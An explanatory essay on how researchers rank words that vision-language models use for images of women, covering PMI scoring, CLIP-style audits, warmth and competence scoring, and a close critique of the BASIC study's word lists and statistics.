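# Measuring gendered word associations in vision-language models by ranking the words they produce for images of women

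## How a ranked list of words for women is made

A generative vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and a text prompt and writes text in reply. Given a photograph of a nurse and a request to describe the person, it returns anything from a sentence to several paragraphs. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) divides such a model into three parts: a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers; a large language model, already trained on text alone; and a small adaptor, which converts the encoder's numbers into the form the language model uses for words. LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo all have this design.

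A vision-language model can describe a picture with any word in its vocabulary, and if it tends to pick different words for women than for men, the difference affects everyone who relies on its descriptions. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) lists content moderation, image retrieval and tools that describe scenes to their users as places where this matters. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard and colleagues, 2024) found that the models mostly write nothing harmful, though some highly offensive text does turn up at large scale. A milder slant is harder to see, because a description of a woman as smiling or elegantly dressed may be accurate. The slant shows only across many descriptions, so researchers collect thousands of them, score each word by how strongly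 it goes with the pictures of women, and publish the highest-scoring words as a list.

Gender in these studies means perceived gender. The label comes from the researcher or from the software that made the image, and nobody asked the people pictured for their gender. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, split 220 face photographs by perceived binary gender. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, searched Google for "man" and "woman" in the main languages of nine world regions, labeled the images by search term, and then checked the labels manually. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, used generated images, which show no real people, and labeled each one by whether they had told the generator to draw a man or a woman.

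The model also receives only an image and a prompt about "this person", without the gender label. If the prompt contained the word "woman", the model would no longer have to infer gender from the image, and any association could come from the word alone. The prompt's wording makes a large difference when the image is unclear. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed four models images of workers whose gender was not visible. Asked what the person was doing, three of the four wrote gender-neutral answers in essentially every case. Asked to guess male or female, all four called the hairdressers male 88 to 97% of the time, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. A picture can therefore produce gendered or gender-neutral text depending on the question, and findings about what a language model writes after the word "woman" do not carry over to what it writes about a picture of a woman.

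### The five steps

In every study, researchers choose images, prompt the model, extract words from its replies, score each word against a comparison set, and keep the k highest-ranked words. A different choice at any step can change the list.

The images may be photographs of real people, such as those in FairFace, a set of 108,501 faces labeled by race, gender and age. But photographs of women and men differ in more than gender. If the women in a collection smile more often than the men, "friendly" will rank higher on the women's list because of the smiles. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to photographs in general in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. They instead use synthetic faces, in which software varies one attribute at a time and holds the rest as constant as possible. Such pictures are called counterfactual images. Results from them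 also depend on how the image generator depicts women.

The next step is to choose the elicitation prompt, the text that accompanies each image. Choi and colleagues used "Describe this person objectively" because, they argued, it implies no situation and offers no options to choose between. This is reasonable, but "objectively" probably suppresses some of the judgements that a looser request would draw out. Asking for a story about the person or a guess at their character would bring in words that a plain description doesn't need.

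Extracting words from a model's replies requires judgment. The crudest method counts every word in a reply, whatever it refers to. In the sentence "The woman stands in an elegant lobby", "elegant" describes the lobby, but a plain count credits it to the woman. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, can keep only the adjectives attached to the person, but it misses some and misreads others. Researchers must also decide whether to count "smile" and "smiling" as one word or two, and what to do with "she", "her" and "woman", which will top any ranking that includes them.

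Scoring gives each word an association score, which measures how much more the word goes with one group's images than with the comparison set. The comparison set may be the men's descriptions alone or the women's and men's descriptions together. The two common scores are pointwise mutual information and the log-odds z-score. The log-odds z-score also accounts for how much evidence supports the difference.

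The last step is to cut the ranking to a top-k list, the k words with the highest scores after any filtering. Choi and colleagues kept 20 words for each group and model. A cutoff of 20 keeps 20 words even if the twentieth has almost no association, and readers can't tell how strong its association is without the scores. Filters matter as much as k does. For example, requiring a word to occur at least ten times can replace much of a list even if the scoring formula stays the same.

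### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often a word occurs in one group's descriptions with how often it occurs in all of them. For a word w and the women's descriptions,

PMI(w; women) = log₂ [ P(w | women) / P(w) ]

where P(w | women) is the word's share of all the words in the women's descriptions and P(w) is its share of all the words in both groups' descriptions. Choi and colleagues use this form, with the logarithm to base 2. A PMI of 0 means that the word is exactly as common for women as it is overall. Each additional point doubles the ratio, and a negative score means that the word is rarer for women than overall.

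Take an invented case. A model has described many pictures, and the women's and men's descriptions hold 50,000 words each, 100,000 in all. Two words from the replies have these counts:

| Word | Women's descriptions | Men's descriptions | Share for women | Share overall | PMI for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loving | 3 | 0 | 0.006% | 0.003% | 1.00 |
| elegant | 120 | 40 | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0.585 |

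"Loving" appears 3 times in the 50,000 words for images of women and 3 times in all 100,000 words, so its share for women is twice its overall share, and its score is log₂ 2 = 1. "Elegant" appears 120 times in the 50,000 and 160 times in the 100,000, a ratio of 1.5, so its score is log₂ 1.5 = 0.585. "Loving" therefore ranks above "elegant".

Most people looking at the counts would hesitate to rank "loving" above "elegant", because the score for "elegant" is based on 160 occurrences and the score for "loving" on only three. If one of those three had appeared in a man's description instead, the PMI of "loving" would have dropped to 0.415, below that of "elegant". PMI is meant to measure the size of a ratio, and it does so here, but it doesn't measure how far that ratio can be trusted.

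The choice of comparison set also changes the scores. "Elegant" is three times as frequent for women as for men, so its logarithmic score is 1.585 when the comparison is with the men's descriptions alone, instead of 0.585 with the pooled texts. "Loving" has no score against the men's descriptions because its frequency there is zero, and the ratio would require dividing by zero. Researchers who compare with the men's texts usually avoid this by adding a small amount to every count. The problem doesn't arise with the pooled texts, since any word that occurs for women also occurs in the pool.

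### Ranked words in books

Before vision-language models existed, linguists had long listed the words that occur with "man" and "woman" in large collections of text, usually one pair of nouns at a time. Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, did this for many pairs at once, from "boy" and "girl" to "wizard" and "witch". They used a parsed corpus of 3.5 million digitised books, which contained about 37 million pairs of a noun and an adjective attached to it. They fitted a statistical model in which each adjective has a background frequency and a deviation from it for male or female nouns, and they ranked the adjectives by deviation. They also proved that a simplified version of the model, with gender as its only feature and without the full model's correction for sparse data, ranks words exactly as PMI does.

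The positive adjectives with the largest deviations for women included "pretty", "beautiful", "lovely" and "chaste", while those for men included "faithful", "responsible", "brave" and "rational". To test whether the adjectives differed in meaning more generally, Hoyle and colleagues used an existing dictionary of adjective senses to sort the 200 highest-ranked adjectives for each gender and sentiment. The women's adjectives were more often about bodies and emotions, a statistically significant difference. Overall sentiment differed little, so a study that measured only sentiment would have missed most of the pattern. The men's adjectives were somewhat more often neutral, and no other difference in sentiment was statistically significant.

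Hoyle and colleagues also checked the ranking against people's judgements. The correlation was a respectable 0.59 for 63 adjectives that an earlier study had classed as stereotypically male or female, and 0.33 for a larger set of 300. Rankings of this kind record how words are used, which can differ from the stereotypes people hold. In the books, "effeminate" describes only men, although people judge it a highly feminine word. "Pregnant" describes almost only women, but as Hoyle and colleagues point out, this need not reflect prejudice. Someone still has to examine the high-scoring words to judge what they show.

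### Models that match and models that write

Much of the auditing of vision-language models concerns a different kind of system, which cannot generate text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in a shared space. During training, each image's true caption serves as the positive example and the other captions in the batch serve as negatives, and the encoders learn to place the image near its own caption (Bordes, Pang et al., 2024, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*). The original model learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. After training, the cosine similarity between any image and any phrase (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) indicates how well they match.

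Researchers auditing such a model have to supply the words themselves. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compiled 374 words, put each into a phrase such as "a photo of a [word] person", and measured the phrase's similarity to the FairFace portraits. Their association score subtracts the average similarity for everyone else from the average for one group, then divides the result by the standard deviation across all the images. In OpenCLIP, an openly trained relative of CLIP, the top word for women was "pretty" among words for appearance (0.68), "bossy" among words for behaviour (0.60) and "princess" among occupations (1.09). A supplied list always has a top word, even when there is practically no association, as with "abnormal" (0.02) among words about criminal justice.

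The supplied list shapes the result in other ways. Mandal and colleagues had CLIP choose the best match for each of their search images from 308 personality adjectives. The most common choices for women were "feminine", "insecure", "patient", "conservative" and "modest", and "feminine" alone made up 30% of the total. CLIP could choose "feminine" only because it was on the list, and the word nearly repeats the search term for images found by searching for "woman". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, by CLIP's developers Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), reports a similar sensitivity to the cut-off for counting a label. When they lowered the cut-off from 4% to 0.5%, the labels disproportionately given to men shifted towards appearance ("suit", "tie"). The label "executive", which had not been applied to women at 4%, was applied to both men and women at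 0.5%.

Hausladen and colleagues found that the phrase "a photo of a person", with no adjective, already matched the faces of Asian women better than those of other groups and the faces of Black men worse. They therefore subtracted this neutral score before comparing adjectives. The subtraction serves roughly the same purpose for a matching model as the comparison set does for written descriptions.

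An audit of a generative model gives up this control over vocabulary. The model supplies the words, so the list can include words that no researcher thought to test. This is the method's main attraction, but it makes the evidence uneven. A matching model returns a similarity for every word and every picture, however rare the word, so no word is left with as little evidence as the three occurrences of "loving". A generative model may write "elegant" 160 times and never write "bossy". The absence of "bossy" does not prove that the model lacks the association, because training may have taught it to avoid the word. A list built from a model's output can therefore differ from its internal associations. Marin-Llobet and colleagues examined the internal activations of four models and found that, for some occupations, the activations leaned female although the answer was male.

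Some audits combine the two approaches by asking a text-generating model about a supplied list of words. Girrbach and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, did this with 22 open-source models, using personality traits, skills and occupations. The models tended to attribute more positive traits to women and more negative ones to men. Hamidieh and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse for OpenCLIP, where the top behavioural word was "ambitious" for men and "bossy" for women. The two studies used different models, words and scoring, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but neither result can be generalised to all vision-language models.

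### Warmth and competence

Several studies classify the words on a list using the Stereotype Content Model from social psychology, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) set out in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content*. The model sorts stereotypes by warmth, which concerns whether a group's intentions seem friendly or hostile, and competence, which concerns its perceived ability to act on them. Many groups score high on one and low on the other, and each combination goes with a different emotion: pity for the warm but incompetent, envy for the competent but cold, admiration for groups high on both and contempt for groups low on both. Housewives are a standard example of a group that is liked, as "sweet and harmless" in Fiske and colleagues' phrase, but not much respected. Career women and feminists tend to be respected but disliked, according to *Stereotypes of Women and Men Across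 Gender Subgroups*. *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* summarises the usual finding that women as a whole are seen as warmer and less competent than men. Counting positive and negative words is therefore a poor test for stereotypes, because a model that called women "loving" and men "capable" would score as positive about both while still reproducing the stereotype. Some words also don't fit the scheme well. "Elegant" describes how someone looks or moves and has no obvious place on either dimension, which is a limitation because many of the words that set women apart, in books at least, are about the body.

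## The BASIC study: top-20 word lists from eight models

In May 2025 Choi and colleagues introduced BASIC, a set of generated images for testing whether vision-language models stereotype people by gender, race or the colour in the picture. For each of eight models, the paper's appendix lists the 20 warmth words and 20 competence words most strongly associated with images of women. The words come from the models' descriptions of the images, and the study also scored every description for warmth and competence by another method. The lists and the scores agree less well than the paper suggests.

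### Images, prompt and models

Choi and colleagues started from 181 occupations and had GPT-4 write five scenes for each. They used Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, to draw each scene once for every combination of gender (man or woman), racial group (six in total) and clothing color (white, red or blue), which made 180 images per occupation. If any of the 180 failed a check for explicit content or for matching its prompt, they dropped the occupation. This left 102 occupations and 18,360 images.

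Half of the images show women, and each is paired with an image of a man of the same race in the same occupation, scene and colour. Women and men appear in each job equally often, so the mix of jobs can't produce a difference between their word lists. It is less certain that the two images in a pair match in every other respect.

Each model received one image at a time with the prompt "Describe this person objectively". The BASIC study set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to 0 for every model that allowed it. At that setting a model always picks its most probable next word, so a second run should give nearly the same text. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but a word that a model would otherwise write in one attempt out of five may never appear.

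The eight models are two sizes each of four open model families: Llama 3.2 (11 and 90 billion parameters), InstructBLIP (7 and 13 billion), Pixtral (12 and 124 billion, the larger called Pixtral Large) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). InstructBLIP dates from 2023, Llama 3.2 and Pixtral from 2024, and the vision version of Qwen 2.5 from early 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of them. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception*, for instance, tests Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers still study the older ones, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues included the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL in their 2026 experiments. The BASIC lists come from models released between 2023 and 2025, and current models may well produce different words.

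### How a word gets onto a list

Before ranking any words, Choi and colleagues filtered them by meaning. They used a Sentence-Transformer, a model that turns text into vectors, with similar vectors for similar meanings. For competence, they used six words that Fiske and colleagues had linked to it ("competent", "confident", "capable", "efficient", "intelligent" and "skillful"). They averaged these words' vectors and scaled the result to length 1 to get the competence direction. They built the warmth direction the same way from words such as "friendly", "trustworthy", "warm" and "sincere". They mention seven warmth words but print only six, so nobody can rebuild that direction exactly from the paper alone.

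They then computed the cosine similarity between each word and a direction, and discarded words that scored between −0.5 and 0.5. They calculated PMI for the remaining words, using the descriptions of all images as the comparison set, and kept the 20 highest-scoring words for each group and model.

Once a word passes the filter, its rank depends only on PMI, so a word that barely counts as warm can top the warmth list. Many words pass both filters. "Skillful" is one of the words used to define the competence direction, but it also passes the warmth filter, and in the smaller InstructBLIP model it ties for first among the warmth words for women.

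The overlap is likely because both directions come from words of praise. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, whose work Choi and colleagues cite as an inspiration, gave each dimension a positive and a negative end in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021). They averaged the vectors of warm words and, separately, those of cold words such as "selfish" and "unfair", and did the same for competence and incompetence. They also tested the result on 3,159 words marked in an existing lexicon as positive or negative on one of the dimensions. With the best word vectors, the method put 85.0% of the warmth words and 85.8% of the competence words on the correct side. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026), a study of how image generators depict disabled people, also uses positive and negative phrases for both dimensions. A negative end helps because opposites such as "warm" and "cold" occur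 in similar sentences and so tend to have similar vectors. Contrasting the two ends removes much of what they share. BASIC has no negative ends, and Choi and colleagues report no test of their directions against a lexicon.

### The warmth words for women

The table lists each model's ten highest-ranked warmth words for images of women, with the PMI of the first and tenth words. B stands for billions of parameters.

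| Model | Ten highest-ranked warmth words for women | PMI, first to tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | loving, generous, flattering, strong, secured, skillfully, reliable, cheerful, trusting, kindness | 0.872 to 0.425 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | intimate, heated, strong, indiscernible, tasting, bright, warm, beauty, enjoys, confident | 0.843 to 0.403 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | skillfully, skillful, suitable, beauty, talented, trust, strong, cheerful, knowledgeable, active | 0.822 to 0.458 |
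| InstructBLIP 13B | beauty, actively, manner, welcoming, fresh, natural, appealing, pleasing, smooth, suitable | 0.894 to 0.186 |
| Pixtral 12B | enjoyable, beauty, heated, warm, comfort, safe, strong, lightly, manner, comfortable | 1.003 to 0.371 |
| Pixtral Large | beauty, smoothly, harmonious, passionately, warm, strong, affectionately, suited, gentle, confident | 0.785 to 0.331 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | secure, comfort, comfortable, stylish, cheerful, enjoying, suitable, smooth, manner, tasting | 1.006 to 0.295 |
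| Qwen 2.5 72B | beauty, manner, pleasant, warm, fine, solid, confident, heated, neutral, active | 0.788 to 0.191 |

"Beauty" is on seven of the eight full lists, all except Qwen 7B's, and ranks first on three. No other word about looks comes close. "Confident" is on all eight lists, though usually lower, and "warm" is on six.

Only Llama 11B has a list that resembles the traditional stereotype of women, with "loving", "generous", "trusting" and "kindness" near the top, so quoting it alone would misrepresent the other seven models. Even the larger Llama model shares just six of the 20 words: "strong", "bright", "warm", "beauty", "enjoys" and "confident". In InstructBLIP 7B, "loving" is on the men's list.

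Many entries don't describe a person. "Tasting" is on the women's lists of Llama 90B and Qwen 7B, "heated" is on four and "manner" on five. "Delicious" and "fluffy" also appear. The method doesn't keep only adjectives or check that a word refers to the person in the picture. BASIC includes bakers, cooks and pastry chefs, so "delicious" probably refers to food. "Heated" probably got through the filter because "warm", one of the words used to define the warmth direction, also describes temperature. The men's lists contain "hot" and "coolness", presumably for the same reason. This casts some doubt on "warm" itself, which could describe a smile, a coat or the lighting.

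Different forms of one word are listed separately. "Skillful" and "skillfully" have the same score in InstructBLIP 7B, as do "comfort" and "comfortable" in Qwen 7B. Two forms can even appear on lists for opposite genders. In Qwen 7B, "secure" is the top warmth word for women, while "secured" is on the men's list, where it may well refer to hair or equipment.

Because the cutoff is fixed at 20, InstructBLIP 13B's list ends with five words that have negative scores. Four of them ("strong", "comfortable", "comfort" and "delicious") also appear on the men's list with positive scores.

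### The competence words for women

The same appendix has a competence list for women from each model. These are the first seven words of each:

| Model | Seven highest-ranked competence words for women |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | graceful, improvement, capable, automatic, capability, strong, secured |
| Llama 3.2 90B | capability, accomplished, career, capable, commanding, competent, strong |
| InstructBLIP 7B | flair, formidable, competent, proficiency, graceful, highly, accomplished |
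| InstructBLIP 13B | assistant, beauty, poised, dedicated, elegant, graceful, expertise |
| Pixtral 12B | satisfaction, enjoyable, beauty, efficient, elegant, graceful, creativity |
| Pixtral Large | assistant, sleekly, beauty, graceful, competence, elegant, efficient |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | secure, elegant, graceful, assistant, advanced, poised, technological |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | poised, elegant, beauty, disciplined, confidence, focused, skills |

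"Elegant" is on seven of the full lists, "graceful" is about as common, and "beauty" is on six. A word's PMI depends only on how often the word occurs, so it is the same whichever list the word is on. In Pixtral 12B, "beauty" therefore scores 0.939 as both a warmth word and a competence word, though most people would say it belongs on neither list.

Some entries do belong on a competence list, such as Llama 90B's "capable", "competent", "accomplished" and "intelligence". Repeated forms make that model's list look slightly better than it is, since "capable" and "capability", "competent" and "competence", and "strong" and "strength" fill six of its 20 places.

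"Assistant" is on six of the women's lists and none of the men's, although both genders appear in the same occupations and scenes. The models may be describing some women as assistants where they give men another title. If so, the filter has counted a lower-status title as a sign of competence. Someone would have to read the descriptions in which the word occurs to find out.

### Scoring a whole description

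Choi and colleagues don't rely on the lists for their main result. They turned each description into a single vector, x, with the same Sentence-Transformer, and treated it as a sum:

x = α_w u_w + α_c u_c + a remainder

Here u_w is the warmth direction, u_c is the competence direction, and the remainder is perpendicular to both. The coefficients α_w and α_c are the description's warmth and competence scores.

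If the two directions were at right angles to each other, each score would simply be the dot product of x with that direction. They probably aren't, since words such as "confident" and "skillful" lie close to both. Let d be the dot product of the two directions, d_w that of x with the warmth direction, and d_c that of x with the competence direction. Taking the dot product of the whole equation with each direction in turn gives

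d_w = α_w + d α_c
d_c = d α_w + α_c

and solving these two equations gives the scores:

α_w = (d_w − d d_c) / (1 − d²)
α_c = (d_c − d d_w) / (1 − d²)

If d is positive, the warmth score of a description falls as the description moves closer to competence, and the reverse is also true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 0.6 and that two descriptions are equally close to the warmth direction:

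| Description | d_w | d_c | Warmth score | Competence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of a man | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Of a woman | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The two texts are equally close to the warmth direction, but the man gets the higher warmth score because his description is further from the competence direction. The subtraction is a mathematically correct way to find two overlapping components, but it changes what "warmth" means, so that a high score indicates more warmth than the text's competence would predict.

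The word filter uses the plain cosine similarity with one direction at a time, without that subtraction. "Skillful" can therefore count as a warmth word on the list and still lower the warmth score of a description that contains it.

### The gender tests

For each model, Choi and colleagues used a paired t-test to compare each description of a man with the description of his female counterpart. The t-statistic is the average man-minus-woman difference divided by its standard error, so a negative value means the women's descriptions scored higher. Choi and colleagues ran the same test on sentiment scores from VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is.

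| Model | Sentiment | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | −6.41 | −35.93 | 28.65 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | −3.66 | −20.55 | 23.72 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | −8.63 | −35.85 | 27.08 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | −8.29 | −20.43 | 35.62 |
| Pixtral 12B | −15.26 | −39.33 | 17.79 |
| Pixtral Large | −7.89 | −28.01 | 12.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.35 | −1.18 (not significant) | −6.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −3.30 | −4.51 | 0.71 (not significant) |

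Women's descriptions were more positive in all eight models and scored higher on competence in seven. Men's descriptions scored higher on warmth in six. In Qwen 7B, competence did not differ significantly, and women's descriptions scored higher on warmth. The paper's summary of the warmth results omits this Qwen 7B result, reporting that men scored higher at p < 0.001 in every model except Qwen 72B.

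These t-statistics are so large partly because there are 9,180 pairs. Dividing t by the square root of that number gives the average difference within pairs, measured in standard deviations of those differences. For competence, this is 0.41 in Pixtral 12B, a moderate difference, and 0.05 in Qwen 72B, a negligible one.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, and they aren't. They come from 510 scenes, each drawn in 18 combinations of race and colour. In the worst case, the 18 pairs from a scene would give no more information than one pair, and every t-statistic would shrink by a factor of about 4.2. The competence result for Llama 11B would be 8.5 and the smallest of the six warmth results that favour men would be 2.9, both still above the usual threshold of about 2. The competence result for Qwen 72B would fall to 1.1 and the reversed warmth result for Qwen 7B to 1.4. Scores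 from the six Llama, InstructBLIP and Pixtral models clearly differ by gender, but the Qwen results are much less certain.

Surprisingly, six of the eight models reverse the usual stereotype of women as warm but less competent. Choi and colleagues offer an explanation for the effects of colour but not for this reversal. Training that discourages demeaning remarks about women might have overcorrected. The scoring method could also have produced some of the result.

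One is the subtraction, which automatically lowers the warmth scores of women's descriptions if they are closer to the competence direction. The two findings would then be partly the same finding. The results for colour fit this suspicion, since blue images scored lower than red ones on competence and higher on warmth in all eight models. But the subtraction can't explain everything, because in Pixtral 12B, blue images scored far below white ones on competence and about the same on warmth. The correlation between the two scores would help to separate the effects, but the paper reports only how each score correlates with VADER (0.014 for competence and 0.189 for warmth).

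The gender words in the descriptions could also affect the scores. A description of a woman usually contains "woman" and "she", and its counterpart contains "man" and "he". The method doesn't remove these words before the Sentence-Transformer encodes the text. If "woman" happens to lie slightly closer than "man" to the competence direction, almost every pair will differ slightly in the same direction, and paired t-tests are good at detecting small, consistent differences. Swapping the gender words in each description and scoring it again would show how much of the result comes from them. Until someone does this, the scores aren't clear evidence that the models praise women's abilities more.

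### Whether the lists support the scores

Choi and colleagues write that the PMI results support both gender findings. For competence, they cite "distinguished", "responsibility" and "intellectual" for men and "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty" for women. Most readers who saw only these six words would conclude that the models describe *men* as more competent. The women's three words describe appearance and bearing, and count as competence words only because they passed the filter.

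No choice of examples could fix this, because the lists can't show which group scores higher. Each gender gets 20 competence words per model, however competent its descriptions sound overall. Finding out which gender gets more competence words in total would require counting them all. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* does this with an existing set of dictionaries, counting words for competence, incompetence, warmth and coldness separately. It divides each count by the number of words in the description, excluding function words such as "the". Choi and colleagues fairly object that counting words ignores context, but their own lists ignore it too.

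The full competence lists fit the scores better than the three quoted words do. "Competent", "capable" and "efficient" appear on women's lists in five models and on no men's list. All five models have large competence differences in favour of women. The three words are missing from the women's lists of both Qwen models, where the difference is tiny or absent. This is reasonable evidence that some models use openly approving words about ability more often for women. It partly restates the scores, since the three words helped define the competence direction, but it would have been a stronger argument than "graceful, elegant, beauty".

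The match is worse for warmth. The BASIC study cites "lively", "welcoming" and "good" for men and "confident", "strong" and "beauty" for women. "Lively" is a good choice because it is on every model's men's list, and "friendly" has a positive score on four of those lists. But "warm" is on six of the women's lists and only one of the men's. In Llama 11B, the women's list has "loving", "generous", "cheerful" and "kindness", while the men's has "trustworthy", "gratitude" and "respect", along with "slicked" and "flavorful". Few people would call the men's list warmer, yet this model's descriptions of men scored far higher on warmth (t = 28.65). The lists and scores agree in InstructBLIP 13B, where the men's list includes "friendly", "pleasant" and "warm", and the women's begins with "beauty", "actively" and "manner".

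Human ratings of the descriptions could show which measurement better matches readers' impressions, but Choi and colleagues report none. For competence, even ratings might not settle the question. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026), people used seven-point scales to rate 1,633 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a person or group it concerns. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.60 for trust and 0.50 for sociability, the two parts of warmth, but only 0.30 for competence. Language models also had difficulty rating competence. Given instructions but no examples, GPT-5.2 chose the same competence level as the human average for 28% of the test sentences, against 24% for a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Most of those sentences came from social media posts with strong opinions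 about politicians and social groups, and a neutral description of a stranger gives a rater even less information.

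## What the scores in the BASIC lists reveal about the counts behind them

The BASIC lists give a score for every word, but Choi and colleagues report neither how many times a model used each word nor a minimum count. A score of 0.872 for "loving" could come from 11 uses or 1,100. Readers can still work out some of the counts, because PMI is calculated from simple fractions and the paper's appendix scores many of the same words more than once. All claims about counts below are inferred from the printed scores.

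### Turning a score back into a share

Suppose a word occurs n times in all the descriptions, and n_F of those uses are in descriptions of women. Suppose also that the descriptions hold N words in total, N_F of them in the women's descriptions. Then

PMI = log₂ [ (n_F / N_F) / (n / N) ] = log₂ [ (n_F / n) / (N_F / N) ] = log₂ (s / q)

where s is the share of the word's uses that fall in women's descriptions and q is the women's share of all the words written. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) uses an equivalent formula, in which q appears as the probability of the gender. Anyone who knows q can run the calculation backwards: s = q × 2^PMI.

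The share s can't exceed 1, so no word can score above log₂(1/q). If women's and men's descriptions contain equal numbers of words, q is one half and the maximum score is 1. Any word that appears only in descriptions of women gets this score, whether it is used once or 500 times.

Linguists know this weakness from their work on pairs of words that occur together. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) argues that PMI ignores the absolute amount of evidence and overvalues sparse words. For two words that occur only together, *Multilingual Multiword Expressions* (2016) shows that PMI reduces to log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the word, so rarer pairs score higher. The BASIC lists differ in that they pair a word with a group of descriptions, so every word on a list, however rare, has the same maximum score. Rare words still tend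 to rank near the top, because a few uses can easily all be for the same gender. If a word has no link to gender, four uses will all be for women about one time in 16, while forty almost never will.

In the women's warmth lists, "secure" in Qwen 7B (1.006) and "enjoyable" in Pixtral 12B (1.003) are at the ceiling. Both scores are slightly above 1 because these models wrote slightly fewer words about women than about men. Llama 11B's highest scores, 1.010 on the women's lists and 0.990 on the men's, allow a check. If both are ceilings, women's descriptions contain 49.7% of the words and men's 50.3%, which add up to 100% as they should.

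The colour lists in the appendix imply that "secure" and "enjoyable" each occurred at least three times in their model's text. These lists rank words for blue, red and white images, and each colour accounts for about a third of the text. A word used once would therefore score about log₂ 3 = 1.585 for its colour and top that list. A word used twice would have at least half its uses in one colour and score about 0.585 or more there, which is still enough for a place on the list. Both words passed the competence filter, but neither is on any of its model's three colour lists for competence.

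The same test works for other words. Only two words on the 24 colour lists for competence (three for each of the eight models) score close to 1.585: "rugged" in InstructBLIP 7B and "consistent" in Qwen 72B. In the other six models, no word that passed the competence filter occurred only once. Thousands of pages of unfiltered text would normally contain many such words. It seems more likely that Choi and colleagues removed the rarest words before ranking, and didn't say so, than that the similarity filter happened to keep only common words.

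### Eleven uses of "loving"

If a word needed a minimum number of uses to be listed, that minimum can't have been high. On Llama 11B's warmth list for women, "cheerful", "trusting" and "kindness" all score 0.425, and "generous" and "flattering" both score 0.788. Ties to three decimal places would be unlikely among words with hundreds of uses each, but they are common among rare words because a word with nine uses, for example, can have only ten different shares, from 0/9 to 9/9.

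With q at 49.7%, the scores convert to simple fractions. A score of 0.425 corresponds to a share of 2/3, 0.788 to 6/7, and the 0.872 for "loving" to 10/11. The scores in the men's list also fit simple fractions, with 3/4 for "flavorful", 5/6 for "coolness" and 5/8 for "credibility".

A share of 2/3 could still be 200 uses out of 300. The colour lists help again here, since three of these women's words also appear on Llama 11B's warmth list for blue images. Their blue scores fit if the blue descriptions hold 33.4% of the words:

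| Word | Score for women | Share for women | Score for blue | Share for blue | Smallest count that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loving | 0.872 | 10/11 | 0.444 | 5/11 | 11 |
| trusting | 0.425 | 2/3 | 0.733 | 5/9 | 9 |
| cheerful | 0.425 | 2/3 | 0.318 | 5/12 | 12 |

The scores for "loving" fit fractions with a denominator of 11 on both lists. Two words from the men's list also each fit one denominator on both lists. "Gratitude" fits 10/11 for men and 8/11 for blue, and "lively" fits 9/13 for men and 8/13 for blue. Five words are very unlikely to match this well by chance, since the blue share is the only adjustable number. Multiples of these counts would fit too, so Llama 11B might have used "loving" 22 times, 20 of them for women. But it probably used each of these words about ten times in 18,360 descriptions.

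A simple fraction doesn't always mean a small count. "Enjoys" scores 0.358 for women, a share of 7/11, but its blue share is 47.0%, which is not a whole number of elevenths. The smallest count that fits both scores is 66. "Generous", "flattering" and "kindness" have no second score to check, so their counts are a guess.

These counts are so small that moving a single use can change a word's rank. If "trusting" has six uses for women and three for men, moving one use from a woman's description to a man's would lower its score to 0.162 and drop it from the list. Moving one from a man's description to a woman's would raise it to sixth place. "Loving" would fall from first to third if one of its ten uses for women had been for a man.

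*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) gives a way to quantify this uncertainty. Its PMI-based measure compares two groups directly and is close to an odds ratio, which has a standard confidence interval. Llama 11B used "trusting" six times for women and three times for men, which gives a 95% interval from half as common for women as for men to eight times as common. These counts are almost no evidence that the model links the word with women. For "loving", with ten uses against one, the interval runs from 1.3 times to about 79 times. That excludes equality, but "loving" is also the top word on its list, and the top word out of many will often look significant by chance. The uses are also not independent, since all ten could come from versions of a single scene.

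In Llama 11B's list, "elegant" scores 0.568, well below "loving". No fraction with a denominator under 50 matches that score, so the model must have used "elegant" at least 50 times. "Elegant" therefore has more evidence behind it than "loving" but a lower score, as in the invented example that introduced PMI.

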